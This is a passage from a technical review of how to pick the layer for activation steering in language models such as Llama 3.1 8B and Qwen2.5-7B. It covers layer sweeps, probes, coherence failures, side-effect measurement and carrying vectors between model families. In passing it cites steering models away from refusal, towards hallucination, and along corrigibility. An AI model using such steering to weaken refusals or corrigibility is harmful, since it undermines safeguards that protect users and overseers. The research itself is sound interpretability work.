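| Coordination with other AI systems | 13 | 11 | 17 |

The best steering layers lie at relative depths of 0.39 to 0.52 in Llama and 0.63 to 0.70 in Qwen. Converting a Llama layer to Qwen by relative depth therefore gives a layer that is too early for every behaviour, by four to eight layers and by 6.6 on average. Using the same layer index is somewhat more accurate but still 4.6 layers too early, and counting back from the last layer is less accurate than either.

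The best Llama layer for steering corrigibility is 14. The counting rules for layer maps give Qwen layers 10 to 14 as candidate counterparts, but the best layer in the Qwen sweep was 18, so a search limited to that range would have missed it.

The direction of the error fits a result from Csordás and colleagues, who removed token information at different depths and found that Qwen3 models needed it until later in the network than Llama did. They tested a different generation of Qwen, so their result is only a possible explanation.

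The seven results all come from one Qwen model and one question format, so they are not independent. Something about how that model picks between two answers could make the best layer later in all seven. The comparison models are also alike. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which Raj also swept, have the same number of layers and width as Llama 3.1 8B. Their best layers were 11 to 13 for Llama 2 and 13 to 15 for Mistral.

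Differences of a single layer deserve little weight. The set used to choose the corrigibility layer had only 68 questions, so a few different answers could change which layer is chosen. Resampling the validation questions and repeating the choice would show which neighbouring layers perform about equally well.

### Larger Qwen2.5 models

Xu's sweep includes three sizes of Qwen2.5. The steering vector, which makes a model explain things by analogy, is the mean difference between prompts that ask for an analogy and prompts that ask for a literal explanation. Xu added it at each layer in turn while the model answered 100 literal prompts. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then rated the answers from 1 to 5 for analogy quality, fluency and relevance to the question. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low.

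| Model | Layers | Best layer, base version | Relative depth | Best layer, instruction-tuned version | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 2 | 0.08 | 9 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 5 | 0.12 | 18 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | 0 | 0.00 | 16 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 15 | 0.48 | 11 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18 | 0.67 | 18 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 29 | 0.62 | 24 | 0.51 |
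| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 45 | 0.71 | 25 | 0.40 |

Xu adds the vector before the block, so layer 18 in this table is what Raj would call layer 17. After this correction, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B peaks within Raj's range of 17 to 19, and Llama 3.1 8B peaks at layer 10, slightly below Raj's range of 12 to 16. The two studies used different behaviours, measures and token positions, so their agreement is good evidence that this Qwen model responds best to steering at a later relative depth than this Llama model.

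A sweep on one Qwen2.5 model doesn't establish the best steering depth for the whole family. Among the instruction-tuned models, the best relative depth falls from 0.67 in the 7B model to 0.51 in the 14B model and 0.40 in the 32B model. The 32B model's best depth is closer to Llama's than to the 7B model's.

The 32B result is also the least certain of the three. At its best layer, the vector hardly changed the model's predictions, with a KL divergence of 0.004 compared with 0.033 in the 7B model. On 300 new prompts, steering raised the 32B model's score from 2.98 to 3.28. When the effect is this small, many layers score nearly the same, and chance can decide which ranks first. On 100 prompts, the standard error of an average score could be about 0.1.

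The choice of strength also makes the selected layers less certain. Scores for all three Qwen models were still rising at strength 2, the largest Xu tried. In the sweep, the best score for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was 3.14, but the same layer later reached 3.78 on the test prompts at strength 2. This suggests that the sweep compared layers at a lower strength. Sweeping the 14B and 32B models with stronger vectors could give different best layers.

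Further training can also move the best layer. It is 15 in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 11 in the instruction-tuned version, and the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B differ by 20 layers. In the Qwen pairs, the analogy vectors themselves were almost the same, with a cosine similarity that peaked at 0.94 to 0.97. A vector can keep its direction through further training while the layer where it works best changes. A sweep should therefore use the exact version of the model that will be steered. (The base Gemma models barely responded at any layer, so their best layers in the table mean little.)

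In the seven instruction-tuned models, the best layer was 6 to 21 layers before the depth where the vector's direction stops changing. The gap was 6 layers in Qwen2.5-7B, 8 in Llama 3.1 8B and 21 in Qwen2.5-32B. Xu suggests that the best layer lies near that depth, which can be found without generating any text. The heuristic gives a rough upper limit at best, and Xu relied on the full sweep for the results.

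### The case for a shared steering band

Other researchers have argued that the best steering depth is about the same in every model. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) steered emotions in three models that accept text, sound and images: Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Phi-4-Multimodal and MiniCPM-o-4.5. They used a separate classifier to measure how much more joyful, angry or sad the generated text became.

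| Model | Layers | Best steering layer | Relative depth | Best probing layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 20 | 0.74 | 27 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 15 | 0.48 | 25 | 0.81 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 19 | 0.54 | 10 | 0.29 |

The best steering layers all fall at relative depths between 0.48 and 0.74, while the best probing layers are spread over most of the depth. Wang and colleagues call the range for steering an "architectural invariant" and recommend choosing a layer from it.

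Three models are too few to support that. If the best layers were placed at random, three of them would fall within a band this narrow about one time in six. The band is also wide in practice, covering eight of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-7B. And it doesn't fit Llama well, since six of the seven behaviours Raj tested in Llama 3.1 8B peaked below 0.48, as did Xu's analogy vector.

The three models may not be independent either. Wang and colleagues say the models share no lineage, but MiniCPM-o-4.5 has 36 layers and a width of 4,096, the same as Qwen3-8B. If it is built on Qwen3-8B, two of the three results come from the Qwen family. MiniCPM-o-4.5's steering peak is also uncertain. When Wang and colleagues added the joy vector at four of its layers at once, the probability of joy rose by only 0.022, with a confidence interval that included zero.

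The study's most useful result for this comparison is its full sweep of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, whose language model has the same number of layers and the same width as Qwen2.5-7B. The sweep required 16,800 generated texts. At the higher of two strengths, joy peaked at layer 18, anger at 17 and sadness at 20. Together with Raj's and Xu's results, this makes layers 17 to 20 a well-supported starting range for 28-layer Qwen2.5 models. The peak for the three emotions combined moved from layer 18 to layer 20 when the strength increased by half, which is another reason to sweep at more than one strength.

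There is better evidence that a middle layer is often usable, even if it isn't the best. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines models finetuned on one narrow subject, such as false facts about baking. The steering vector was the average activation after finetuning minus the average before it. The researchers added it halfway up the model and searched for the greatest strength at which the text stayed coherent. The steered text resembled the finetuning material in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

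For Qwen2.5-7B, the halfway point is about layer 14, three to five layers below Raj's best layers. But narrow training leaves an unusually strong trace, so an ordinary steering vector may be more sensitive to a poorly chosen layer.

### Why a good reading layer can be a poor steering layer

Choosing the steering layer by where a probe works best would save compute, because training a probe at each layer takes less compute than generating text at each layer. Sadeghi and Becker tested probing and steering at ten depths. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B, which both have 32 layers. For truthfulness, the steering effect is the change in the gap between the log-probabilities of the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, it is the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words.

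| Layer | Llama: truthfulness probe (AUROC) | Llama: truthfulness steering | Llama: sentiment steering | Qwen: truthfulness probe (AUROC) | Qwen: truthfulness steering | Qwen: sentiment steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.071 | 0.874 | 0.063 | 0.040 |
| 8 | 0.931 | 0.309 | 0.228 | 0.916 | 0.196 | 0.229 |
| 10 | 0.946 | **0.455** | 0.300 | 0.932 | 0.269 | 0.364 |
| 12 | 0.958 | 0.427 | 0.457 | 0.938 | 0.308 | 0.460 |
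| 14 | **0.960** | 0.333 | 0.849 | 0.961 | **0.600** | 0.589 |
| 16 | 0.959 | 0.194 | 1.109 | **0.966** | 0.562 | 0.668 |
| 18 | 0.952 | 0.117 | 1.065 | 0.965 | 0.289 | 1.050 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 1.097 | 0.961 | 0.121 | 1.041 |
| 24 | 0.939 | 0.041 | 0.974 | 0.955 | 0.096 | 1.266 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | **1.135** | 0.945 | 0.136 | **1.359** |

Probe AUROC varies by at most 0.04 from layer 12 (three-eighths of the way through the models) upward. This holds for every model and concept, including Gemma and a third concept, whether the model could answer a trivia question. The steering effect varies much more over the same layers. In Llama, the truthfulness probe at layer 28 is almost as good as the best one, but the steering effect there is only about 2% of its peak.

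A probe can work at a layer where steering fails, because information written into the residual stream usually stays there. The probe can read it long after the model has finished using it, but steering works only if later layers or the output matrix respond to the change. If the layers that compare possible answers have already run, adding a vector for truthfulness can't affect that comparison.

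A layer can also be too early. The model may not yet have computed the trait, or later layers may overwrite the added vector. In Llama, the effect at layer 4 was slightly negative.

Sentiment follows a different pattern, probably because of how Sadeghi and Becker measured it. They ended each review with "Overall, the experience was" and looked only at the model's next word. A vector added at a late layer can raise the scores of words such as "great" almost directly, without affecting much of the model's processing. The truthfulness test compares whole answers, whose wording depends on the question. A late layer that performs well on a next-word test may therefore have little effect on the content of a longer answer.

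Some of the rise for sentiment could also come from the strength of the intervention. Sadeghi and Becker set a separate limit on the side effect at each layer, and for truthfulness in Llama the limit was about 15 times higher at layer 28 than at layer 4. If the limits for sentiment grew in the same way, they allowed a larger disturbance in the upper layers. For truthfulness, the effect disappeared in the upper layers even though the higher limits favored them.

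On truthfulness, Qwen again peaked later than Llama, at layer 14 compared with layer 10. The same layers were best in the second half of the held-out data, and also when Sadeghi and Becker replaced the mean difference with the best direction between it and the probe. However, the gap is smaller than in Raj's sweep, and the true peaks could lie between the tested layers.

The sweep also never steered the state directly after a full-attention layer, because all ten steered layers are even-numbered and the full-attention layers of Qwen3.5-9B are 3, 7, 11 and every fourth layer after that. A sweep of a Qwen3.5 model should include at least one complete group of four layers near the peak.

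Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that the best layer for reading an emotion can be a poor one for steering it. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, their probe worked best at the last layer, but adding the joy vector there raised the probability of joy by only 0.021, about the same as a random vector. Adding vectors at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised it by 0.549, which they describe as roughly 26 times as much.

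That ratio compares four additions with one. Layer 18 alone gave a rise of 0.152, about seven times the effect at the last layer. Even this smaller ratio is unreliable, because the effect at the last layer could be zero. The probe had reached 95% of its peak accuracy by layer 20, the best steering layer. In this model, choosing the first layer where the probe comes close to its peak accuracy, instead of the layer where it peaks, would have led to the right layer. The same rule would not have worked in MiniCPM-o-4.5, where the probe peaked nine layers before steering did.

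To explain the gap, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The word for the target emotion typically first appeared among the top 50 candidates at layer 23, a few layers after the steering peak. They propose that steering works while the model holds the emotion in a stable form but has not yet turned it into a choice of words. They express this as a formula:

$$\text{effect}(\ell) \propto \max(0,\; p_\ell-\theta)\,\max(0,\; L-1-\ell-\tau)$$

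Here $p_\ell$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\theta$ and $\tau$ are thresholds. The first factor requires the information to be readable, and the second requires enough layers to remain.

The formula has little predictive value so far, though the idea behind it is plausible. Wang and colleagues fitted both thresholds separately for each model to predict a single number, the best layer. The prediction was exact for Qwen, one layer off for Phi-4 and nine layers off for MiniCPM. The predicted layer also depends heavily on the thresholds. With Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness scores for Llama and $\tau = 0$, raising $\theta$ from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the predicted peak from layer 4 to layer 12. No positive $\tau$ explains why sentiment steering in Qwen3.5-9B was strongest at layer 28, with only three layers after it.

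A probe sweep is still useful for ruling out layers where the trait isn't yet readable, but the cut-off has to be generous. Keeping only the layers within 0.01 AUROC of the best would have excluded layer 10 of Llama, where truthfulness steering worked best.

### How much the best layer varies between prompts

All these sweeps use the same layer for every prompt. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) looked for the best layer for each prompt, using 13 sets of 1,000 two-choice questions about personality and risky behaviour. For each question, they added the mean difference at seven strengths and fitted a line to the change in the model's preference for the target answer. They computed the slope, which measures how well steering works, at every layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

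The best layer for an individual question differed from the best fixed layer by an average of 3.8 of Llama's 32 layers (about 12% of its depth) and 6.5 of Qwen's 40 (about 17%). Using the best layer for each question would have increased the slope by an average of 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen.

Those gains are an upper limit, because Gadgil and colleagues found the best layer for each question by testing that same question. A slightly different wording might have a different best layer. To test whether the best layer is predictable, they trained a small neural network to choose a layer from the text of the prompt. On new questions, the network's choices worked better than a fixed layer in both models, so the best layer is at least partly predictable.

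The larger variation in Qwen may be unrelated to the model family. The Qwen model is twice the size of the Llama model and has eight more layers. Both models are older than the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models in the other sweeps.

Because of this variation, the choice of validation prompts matters in a fixed-layer sweep. A sweep on political questions can select a layer that works less well on medical ones. If the vector has to work across several subjects, it makes sense to plot the sweep for each subject separately and choose a layer that does reasonably well on all of them, even if another layer has a slightly higher average. If the best layers for different subjects are far apart, choosing a layer for each prompt may be worth the extra work. Training Gadgil and colleagues' method requires no additional steering runs, because a full sweep already identifies the best layer for every prompt.

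## Why a vector added at the wrong depth can break coherence

A steering vector can change a model's behaviour but also make its text incoherent, so that the model repeats a phrase, drifts to another subject or never finishes its answer. Adding the vector at the wrong layer can cause this in three ways. The vector may be too large relative to the residual stream at that layer, its direction may represent something else there, or later layers may transform it into something unintended.

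### Relative strength

The norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth because every layer adds to it, and the amount of growth differs between models. A vector of fixed length can therefore be a large change at an early layer and a negligible one at a late layer.

Each attention and feed-forward step first rescales the residual stream to a standard size, so it responds mainly to the stream's direction. Adding a vector much shorter than the stream barely changes that direction, but adding one several times longer almost entirely determines it. The rescaling then shrinks the information the model had already computed about the text.

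Relative strength, as Raj defines it, is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the stream:

$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\,\lVert v_\ell\rVert}{r_\ell}, \qquad r_\ell = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_\ell\rVert$$

Here $\alpha$ is the coefficient, $v_\ell$ is the steering vector and $r_\ell$ is the stream's average length at layer $\ell$ on unsteered text. (It is safer to leave the first token out of this average, because in many models its activation is far longer than the others.)

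The following example uses invented lengths. It adds the same vector at two layers with a coefficient of 1 and assumes the vector is at right angles to the stream.

| | Layer 5 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the vector | 4 | 4 |
| Length of the residual stream | 5 | 40 |
| Relative strength | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Angle by which the stream turns | 39° | 6° |

Suppose a researcher tunes the coefficient at layer 25 and settles on 3, which gives a relative strength of 0.3. At layer 5, the same coefficient gives a relative strength of 2.4, so the added vector is more than twice as long as the residual stream vector. Matching the original 0.3 there would take a coefficient of 0.375.

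An unscaled mean difference partly corrects for differences in activation length between layers, since it tends to be longer where the activations are longer. The correction is lost when a researcher rescales the vector to length 1 or takes it from another layer or model. Readers then can't judge how strong the intervention is from the coefficient alone.

No single relative strength is safe everywhere. Raj used 0.20 to compare depths. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, built a Qwen3.5-4B writing tool with sliders that go up to 1.5. Their formula multiplies the coefficient by the stream's length at the current token, so the slider value is the relative strength. In a pilot sweep, layers 18 to 24 gave visible changes and fluent text, and they chose layer 21. Most of their vectors came from differences among 30 drafts of the same text, and such vectors may disturb the model less than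 a direction it rarely uses. Even so, 16 users gave the sliders a median rating of 4.5 out of 7 for changing only what their labels described.

Converting an existing setup to relative strength can also reduce accuracy. In *Control Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) trained a small network to choose a steering direction for every token in Gemma 2 2B. With a fixed coefficient, the model got 55.7% of grade-school maths problems right. When they scaled the coefficient to the stream's length at each token, accuracy fell to 41.4%, below the unsteered model's 54.6%. They attribute the drop to the network having learned its choices together with the fixed coefficient. Relative strength is useful for choosing which strengths to try, but the results still need testing.

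### How a concept's direction changes between layers

A vector can point in the wrong direction for the layer it is added to, even at the right strength. Xu found that a trait's direction changes quickly in the early layers, so a vector from layer 20 may fit poorly at layer 5.

When a vector fits the new layer poorly, people may also be tempted to add it at too high a strength. Suppose the vector has a cosine of 0.3 with the direction that works at that layer. Only 30% of its length acts along that direction, so it has to be 3.3 times as long to have the original effect. The model then shows more of the trait, but the part of the vector at right angles, which does something else, is 3.2 times the length of the original vector.

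Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, tested whether the effect of a steering vector added at an early layer comes to match the vector trained for a later layer. They used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer to improve maths answers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then added each vector at its own layer and measured how the residual stream changed at every layer above. Within a few layers, the change was nearly at right angles to the vector trained for the layer where it was measured.

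This is weaker evidence of a changing direction than it seems, because training ran separately for each layer and several unrelated directions might improve maths answers. Sinii and colleagues tested this possibility by training new vectors at layers 14 and 15, constrained to be at right angles to the original ones. Neither worked as well as the originals, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Xu's comparison of neighbouring layers is more direct evidence for ordinary steering vectors, because the mean difference is calculated with the same formula at every layer.

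### How later layers transform the vector

The change that reaches the end of the model has two parts:

$$x'_{L-1} - x_{L-1} = \alpha v + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1}\left(c'_k - c_k\right)$$

Here $c_k$ is what layer $k$ normally adds to the stream and $c'_k$ is what it adds after steering at layer $\ell$. The first part, $\alpha v$, is the same wherever the vector is added. The second part is the resulting change in what the later layers add, which is zero if the vector is added after the last layer. A vector added early can change the output of dozens of layers, each also affected by the changes in the layers before it, and the total change may be much larger than the vector itself.

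Sinii and colleagues measured how these reactions build up in Qwen. One layer above the addition, the change was almost the same for every token, and its cosine similarity to the average change was at least 0.8. In higher layers the change depended more on the text, though the cosine never fell below 0.3 and rose again in the later layers. Llama showed a similar pattern, with the lowest cosines in the middle of the model.

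The exact layer can also matter. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors trained at layers 23 and 24 raised average maths accuracy from 14% without steering to only about 21%, compared with 36% at layer 22 and 38% at layer 25. Sinii and colleagues traced the drop to the normalization step at the start of layer 25. A researcher who tests every fourth layer could land on such a layer and wrongly rule out the layers around it.

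After the last layer, only the final normalization and the output matrix remain, so a vector added there raises the scores of the tokens it aligns with, whatever the text is about. In the Qwen model, it mainly raised the score of "To". When Sinii and colleagues removed the vector and put "To" at the end of each prompt instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points. That was about three-quarters of the vector's gain, so most of the gain came from a better first word rather than better reasoning.

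In Llama, the vector mainly promoted "Step", and its effect was weaker. When the model always chose the most likely token, putting "Step" in the prompt worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest this happened because the vector keeps acting on every later token, where it is no longer useful.

As a simplified example, suppose a vector adds 3 to the score of "To" at every position, which multiplies the odds of that token by 20. At the start of an answer, where "To" has a probability of 10%, this raises it to 69%. In the middle of a sentence, where the probability is 0.01%, it rises only to 0.2%, which leaves the text unharmed. If the vector adds 10 instead, the odds grow about 22,000 times and "To" reaches 69% even in the middle of a sentence, so the model writes it again and again. A late vector can therefore seem harmless over a wide range of strengths and then suddenly cause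 repetition.

### Measuring the side effect on neutral text

To measure the damage, a researcher runs text unrelated to the trait, such as encyclopedia articles, through the model with and without steering. The side effect is the average KL divergence between the two sets of next-token predictions:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{w} p_t(w)\,\log\frac{p_t(w)}{p'_t(w)}$$

where $p_t(w)$ is the unsteered probability of token $w$ at position $t$, $p'_t(w)$ is the steered probability and $T$ is the number of positions. If the unsteered probabilities of three possible tokens are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and steering changes them to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the KL divergence is 0.085. With no change it is 0.

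If adding the vector at either of two layers produces the same change in behaviour, the layer with the smaller side effect is usually the better choice. Measuring the side effect doesn't require generating text, so doing so at every layer and strength takes little compute.

A test on neutral text can miss failures that build up during generation, because the model predicts each token from words that a person wrote. When the model writes its own answer, one odd word becomes part of the context for the next. If steering gives each token a 1% chance of sending the answer off course, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of going wrong somewhere. A small average side effect therefore doesn't guarantee coherent answers, and checking for coherence still requires reading some complete ones.

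### Coherence at early and late layers

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) provides the clearest comparison of steering depth and strength in Llama. It is a benchmark for steering a model to answer in a chosen language, with 70 questions in each of 32 languages. The main steering vector is the mean difference between text in the target language and text in the source language. The score combines how often the answer is in the right language with how relevant it is to the question.

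In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a vector added at early layers needed a strength of only 1 to score above 80%, and stronger vectors there severely damaged coherence. Later layers needed more strength, and a strength of 5 worked best around layer 20. When the vector was added at late layers, the answers kept their quality even at high strengths.

*CLaS-Bench* attributes this to later layers storing language more modularly, so that a vector can change the language without disturbing much else. But differences in the stream's length would produce the same pattern. The experiment scales every vector to length 1 before applying the strength, so the same setting adds a vector that is larger relative to the stream wherever the stream is shorter. If length were the whole explanation, the stream at layer 20 would be about five times as long as at the early layers where a strength of 1 worked. Repeating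 the sweep with the strength set in proportion to the stream's length would separate the two explanations.

Cho and colleagues, who worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, also found that large coefficients in early layers hurt performance. They attribute the damage to the growth of the residual stream. The pattern is therefore not unique to Llama, but in both studies the strength of the intervention changes with depth.

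The late-layer result may also depend on the task. A vector for French can raise the scores of French words at every position, which is what the task requires. Raising the scores of particular words would not help with truthfulness, which Sadeghi and Becker could barely steer from the upper layers of Llama. When text stays coherent after late steering, the vector may just be having very little effect.

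In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards irrelevant topics to see whether they would notice and return to the question. The steering directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. For Llama-3.3-70B, the autoencoder came from layer 50 of 80, but adding its directions at layer 33 produced better output than adding them at layer 50. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the extra layers after layer 33 give the model more opportunity to process and correct the disturbance.

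This result shows that a vector can work at a layer other than the one it came from. In one answer, a direction for body positions still produced text about standing and sitting, even though it was added 17 layers before the one it came from. But McKenzie and colleagues give no scores for the two layers, and they chose layer 33 partly because it showed the self-correction they wanted to study, so "better output" does not mean that layer 33 would be better for controlling a trait.

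They also made vectors from Wikipedia articles using activations at layer 33 itself. With these vectors, 3.6% of answers included a successful self-correction, compared with 3.8% for the directions from layer 50. The layer mismatch made no clear difference to self-correction, but this is weak evidence about how coherent the rest of the text was.

The strength at which text broke down also varied between directions at the same layer. McKenzie and colleagues found that a single strength produced gibberish with some directions and had too little effect with others. They therefore adjusted the strength for each direction until the model's first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100. Useful steering should cause much less disruption, but each vector still needs to be tuned separately.

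### Capability budgets

A model can write fluent text and still have lost some of its abilities. Before choosing the coefficient, Raj limited the loss of accuracy to 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). For every model, behaviour and steering direction, he then selected the coefficient with the largest effect within that limit. To be cautious, he applied the limit to the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy, not to the average change.

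Four models, seven behaviours and two directions give 56 cases, of which only 24 had a usable coefficient with a 1-point budget. When Raj tested these 24 settings on new questions, 23 still changed the behaviour, but only 9 (37.5%) also stayed within the budget. With a 3-point budget, 55 cases had a usable coefficient and 40 of them (72.7%) passed both tests. A 5-point budget improved this only slightly, to 43 of 56 (76.8%).

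The low figure at the 1-point limit exaggerates the damage. Suppose steering changes the answers to 6% of 1,500 questions, improving half and worsening half. The average loss is zero, but the lower end of the confidence interval is more than one point below zero, so the setting fails. Raj makes the same argument about this strict limit. Three points is a more practical limit for test sets of this size.

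Settings that stayed within the budget on these benchmarks still harmed performance elsewhere. At the 3-point settings, accuracy on grade-school maths fell by an average of 10 points, although each case used only 64 questions and the drop was clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose by 6.6% on Wikipedia text. Relative strength was a good guide to the loss in prediction quality, with a rank correlation of 0.91 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.71 in Qwen2.5-7B.

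In 12 of 288 sets of written answers, at least one answer was also still running after 4,096 tokens. All 12 sets came from Llama 3.1 8B, seven when Raj steered it away from refusal and five when he steered it towards hallucination. In both cases, he used the layers that his own sweep had selected, so incoherent text alone does not show that a vector is at the wrong depth.

### Finding the cause of a failure

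Suppose that a vector from Qwen produces incoherent text at some layer of Llama. The depth may be wrong, the strength excessive, or the vector or feature map bad. The following tests help to separate these causes:

1. Run Llama with the steering code active and a coefficient of 0. The output should match that of the unsteered model. If it doesn't, the code has a bug.
2. Measure the stream's length at the chosen layer and try relative strengths from about 0.02 to 0.5. At each one, record the change in behaviour and the side effect, and read a few complete answers.
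3. Add about 20 random vectors of the same length at the same layer.
4. Compute Llama's own mean difference at that layer from the same examples, and repeat the strength sweep with it.
5. Repeat the sweep with Llama's own vectors at other layers, computing a new vector at each.
6. Add the original vector to Qwen at the layer it came from.

| Cause | Imported vector at lower strength | Llama's own vector, same layer | Llama's own vectors, other layers | Original vector in Qwen |
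|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive strength | Works, with coherent text | Works at lower strength | Work at suitable strengths | Works |
| Wrong depth | Little useful effect | Little useful effect | Work at some layers | Works |
| Bad vector | Little useful effect | Little useful effect | Little useful effect | Little useful effect |
| Bad feature map | Little useful effect | Works | Work at some layers | Works |

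The random vectors show whether the damage depends on direction. If most of them also make the text incoherent, the added vector is too long for that layer, and its strength has to be reduced before the other tests are of much use. If the text stays coherent, the imported vector's direction is the more likely cause.

Random vectors should not produce the trait itself. In Raj's tests, the real vectors changed the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.088 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.081 in Qwen2.5-7B. Random vectors of equal length barely changed it in either model.

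However, a random vector may do less damage than a real one of the same length, because the model hardly uses most random directions. Raj therefore ran a second control, adjusting the random vectors until the KL divergence they caused on 48 unrelated prompts was within 10% of the real vector's. They still had almost no effect on the behaviour. This control is worth adding when the imported vector changes the behaviour but also has a large side effect, because it shows whether general disruption could explain the change.

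The wrong depth and too high a coefficient can occur together, because a vector at the wrong depth often has a weak effect, which leads people to raise the coefficient until the text breaks. Lowering the coefficient then makes the text coherent again but brings back the weak effect, and tests at other layers show that the depth was wrong. Readers also can't use the table to tell a bad feature map from a model that represents the trait differently, since Llama's own vector would work in both cases.

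### Testing depth mismatch between Qwen and Llama

None of these studies transfers a vector from one model family to another and varies only the layer where it is added. Raj computes separate vectors in each model, and the results on early and late layers come from steering within a single model. The claim that a depth mismatch between Qwen and Llama breaks coherence is therefore an inference from the mechanisms above.

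An experiment on sycophancy could directly test whether adding a vector at the wrong depth breaks coherence. A researcher could fit a feature map between Raj's best layers for this behaviour (18 in Qwen2.5-7B and 16 in Llama 3.1 8B), convert the Qwen vector once, and add the result at Llama layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28, with the same relative strength at each.

Some layers may be easier to disrupt than others whatever the vector, so each layer needs three comparisons at the same relative strength:

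- the Qwen vector, converted with a new feature map fitted to that Llama layer
- Llama's own sycophancy vector from that layer
- random vectors

If mismatch causes the damage, the vector converted for layer 16 should have a larger side effect and produce less coherent text at layer 4 than the vector converted for layer 4. The gap should be smaller at layers closer to 16. If both converted vectors and Llama's own vector do equally badly at layer 4, the layer itself is probably the problem. If all the vectors leave the text coherent once their relative strength is equal, vector length probably caused the failures with a fixed coefficient.

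The feature maps may fit some layers better than others, which could look like an effect of depth. The researcher would therefore need to measure each map's error on held-out text and repeat the experiment with several behaviours and in the opposite direction, from Llama to Qwen.

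## Carrying a steering vector from one family to another

The experiment just described requires converting a Qwen vector into a Llama vector, which matching the layers doesn't do. Steering in the other direction also requires a conversion. A steering vector from Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, while the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584, so the two can't be added. Dropping the last 512 numbers would make the code run, but the remaining numbers still wouldn't correspond to Qwen's.

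The mistake is easier to miss when the two models have the same width. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B both use 4,096 numbers per token, so adding a raw Llama vector to Qwen causes no error, but the vector's direction there is arbitrary. Two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so the raw vector would probably act like a random one. Random vectors barely changed behaviour in Raj's tests.

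A layer map only says where to add the vector, so a transfer also needs a feature map.

### Steps in a transfer

1. Pick a layer in the source model and a layer in the target model.
2. Run several thousand neutral texts, unrelated to the trait, through both models and save the activations at the last token.
3. Fit a feature map that predicts the target's activations from the source's.
4. Multiply the source's steering vector by the map.
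5. Rescale the result to length 1 and choose a new strength for the target.
6. Compare its effect with that of the target's own mean difference at the same layer and with the same side effect.

The texts in step 2 should be neutral because a map fitted on examples of the trait could learn only to send one model's mean difference to the other's. It would appear to work on that trait but might fail on every other. Sadeghi and Becker used 6,400 sentences from Wikipedia, each once in full and once cut off halfway at a word boundary, so that the last token fell on the same word in every model.

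Step 5 matters because the length of the residual stream varies widely between models. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker used, it was about 10 in Llama 3.1 8B, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma 3 12B. Relative strength corrects for most of this difference, but not all of it. A relative strength of 0.1 had about 100 times the side effect in Gemma that it had in the other two models, so Sadeghi and Becker used 0.01 for Gemma.

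Step 6 needs labelled examples for the target model, and anyone who has them can compute the target's own vector instead of transferring one. The comparison is still worth making on a few well-studied traits, to find out whether the map is good enough to use for traits without labels.

### Affine and orthogonal maps

An affine map multiplies the source activation by a matrix and adds a fixed offset:

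$$h_B \approx M h_A + b$$

Sadeghi and Becker fit it by ridge regression, which minimises

$$\sum_x \lVert h_B(x) - M h_A(x) - b\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert M\rVert_F^2$$

over the neutral texts $x$. From Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen2.5-7B, $M$ has 3,584 rows and 4,096 columns, or 14.7 million numbers. With that many, the map could easily fit accidents of the training texts, so the second term penalises large entries. The researcher picks the penalty $\alpha$ that predicts held-out texts best.

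The alternative is orthogonal Procrustes, which allows only rotations and reflections. After subtracting each model's average activation, compute the cross-covariance matrix and its singular value decomposition, and then discard the singular values $S$:

$$C = \sum_x (h_B - \bar h_B)(h_A - \bar h_A)^\top = U S V^\top, \qquad Q = U V^\top$$

$Q$ preserves all lengths and angles when the two models have the same width. When it maps from 4,096 dimensions to 3,584, it has to drop 512 directions. It is much less free to overfit than ridge regression, but it can't account for a feature that is stronger, relative to other features, in one model than in the other.

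### Why a probe goes through the reverse map

A steering vector is a change in the activation. If the source's state moves from $h_A$ to $h_A + \delta$, the predicted state of the target moves by

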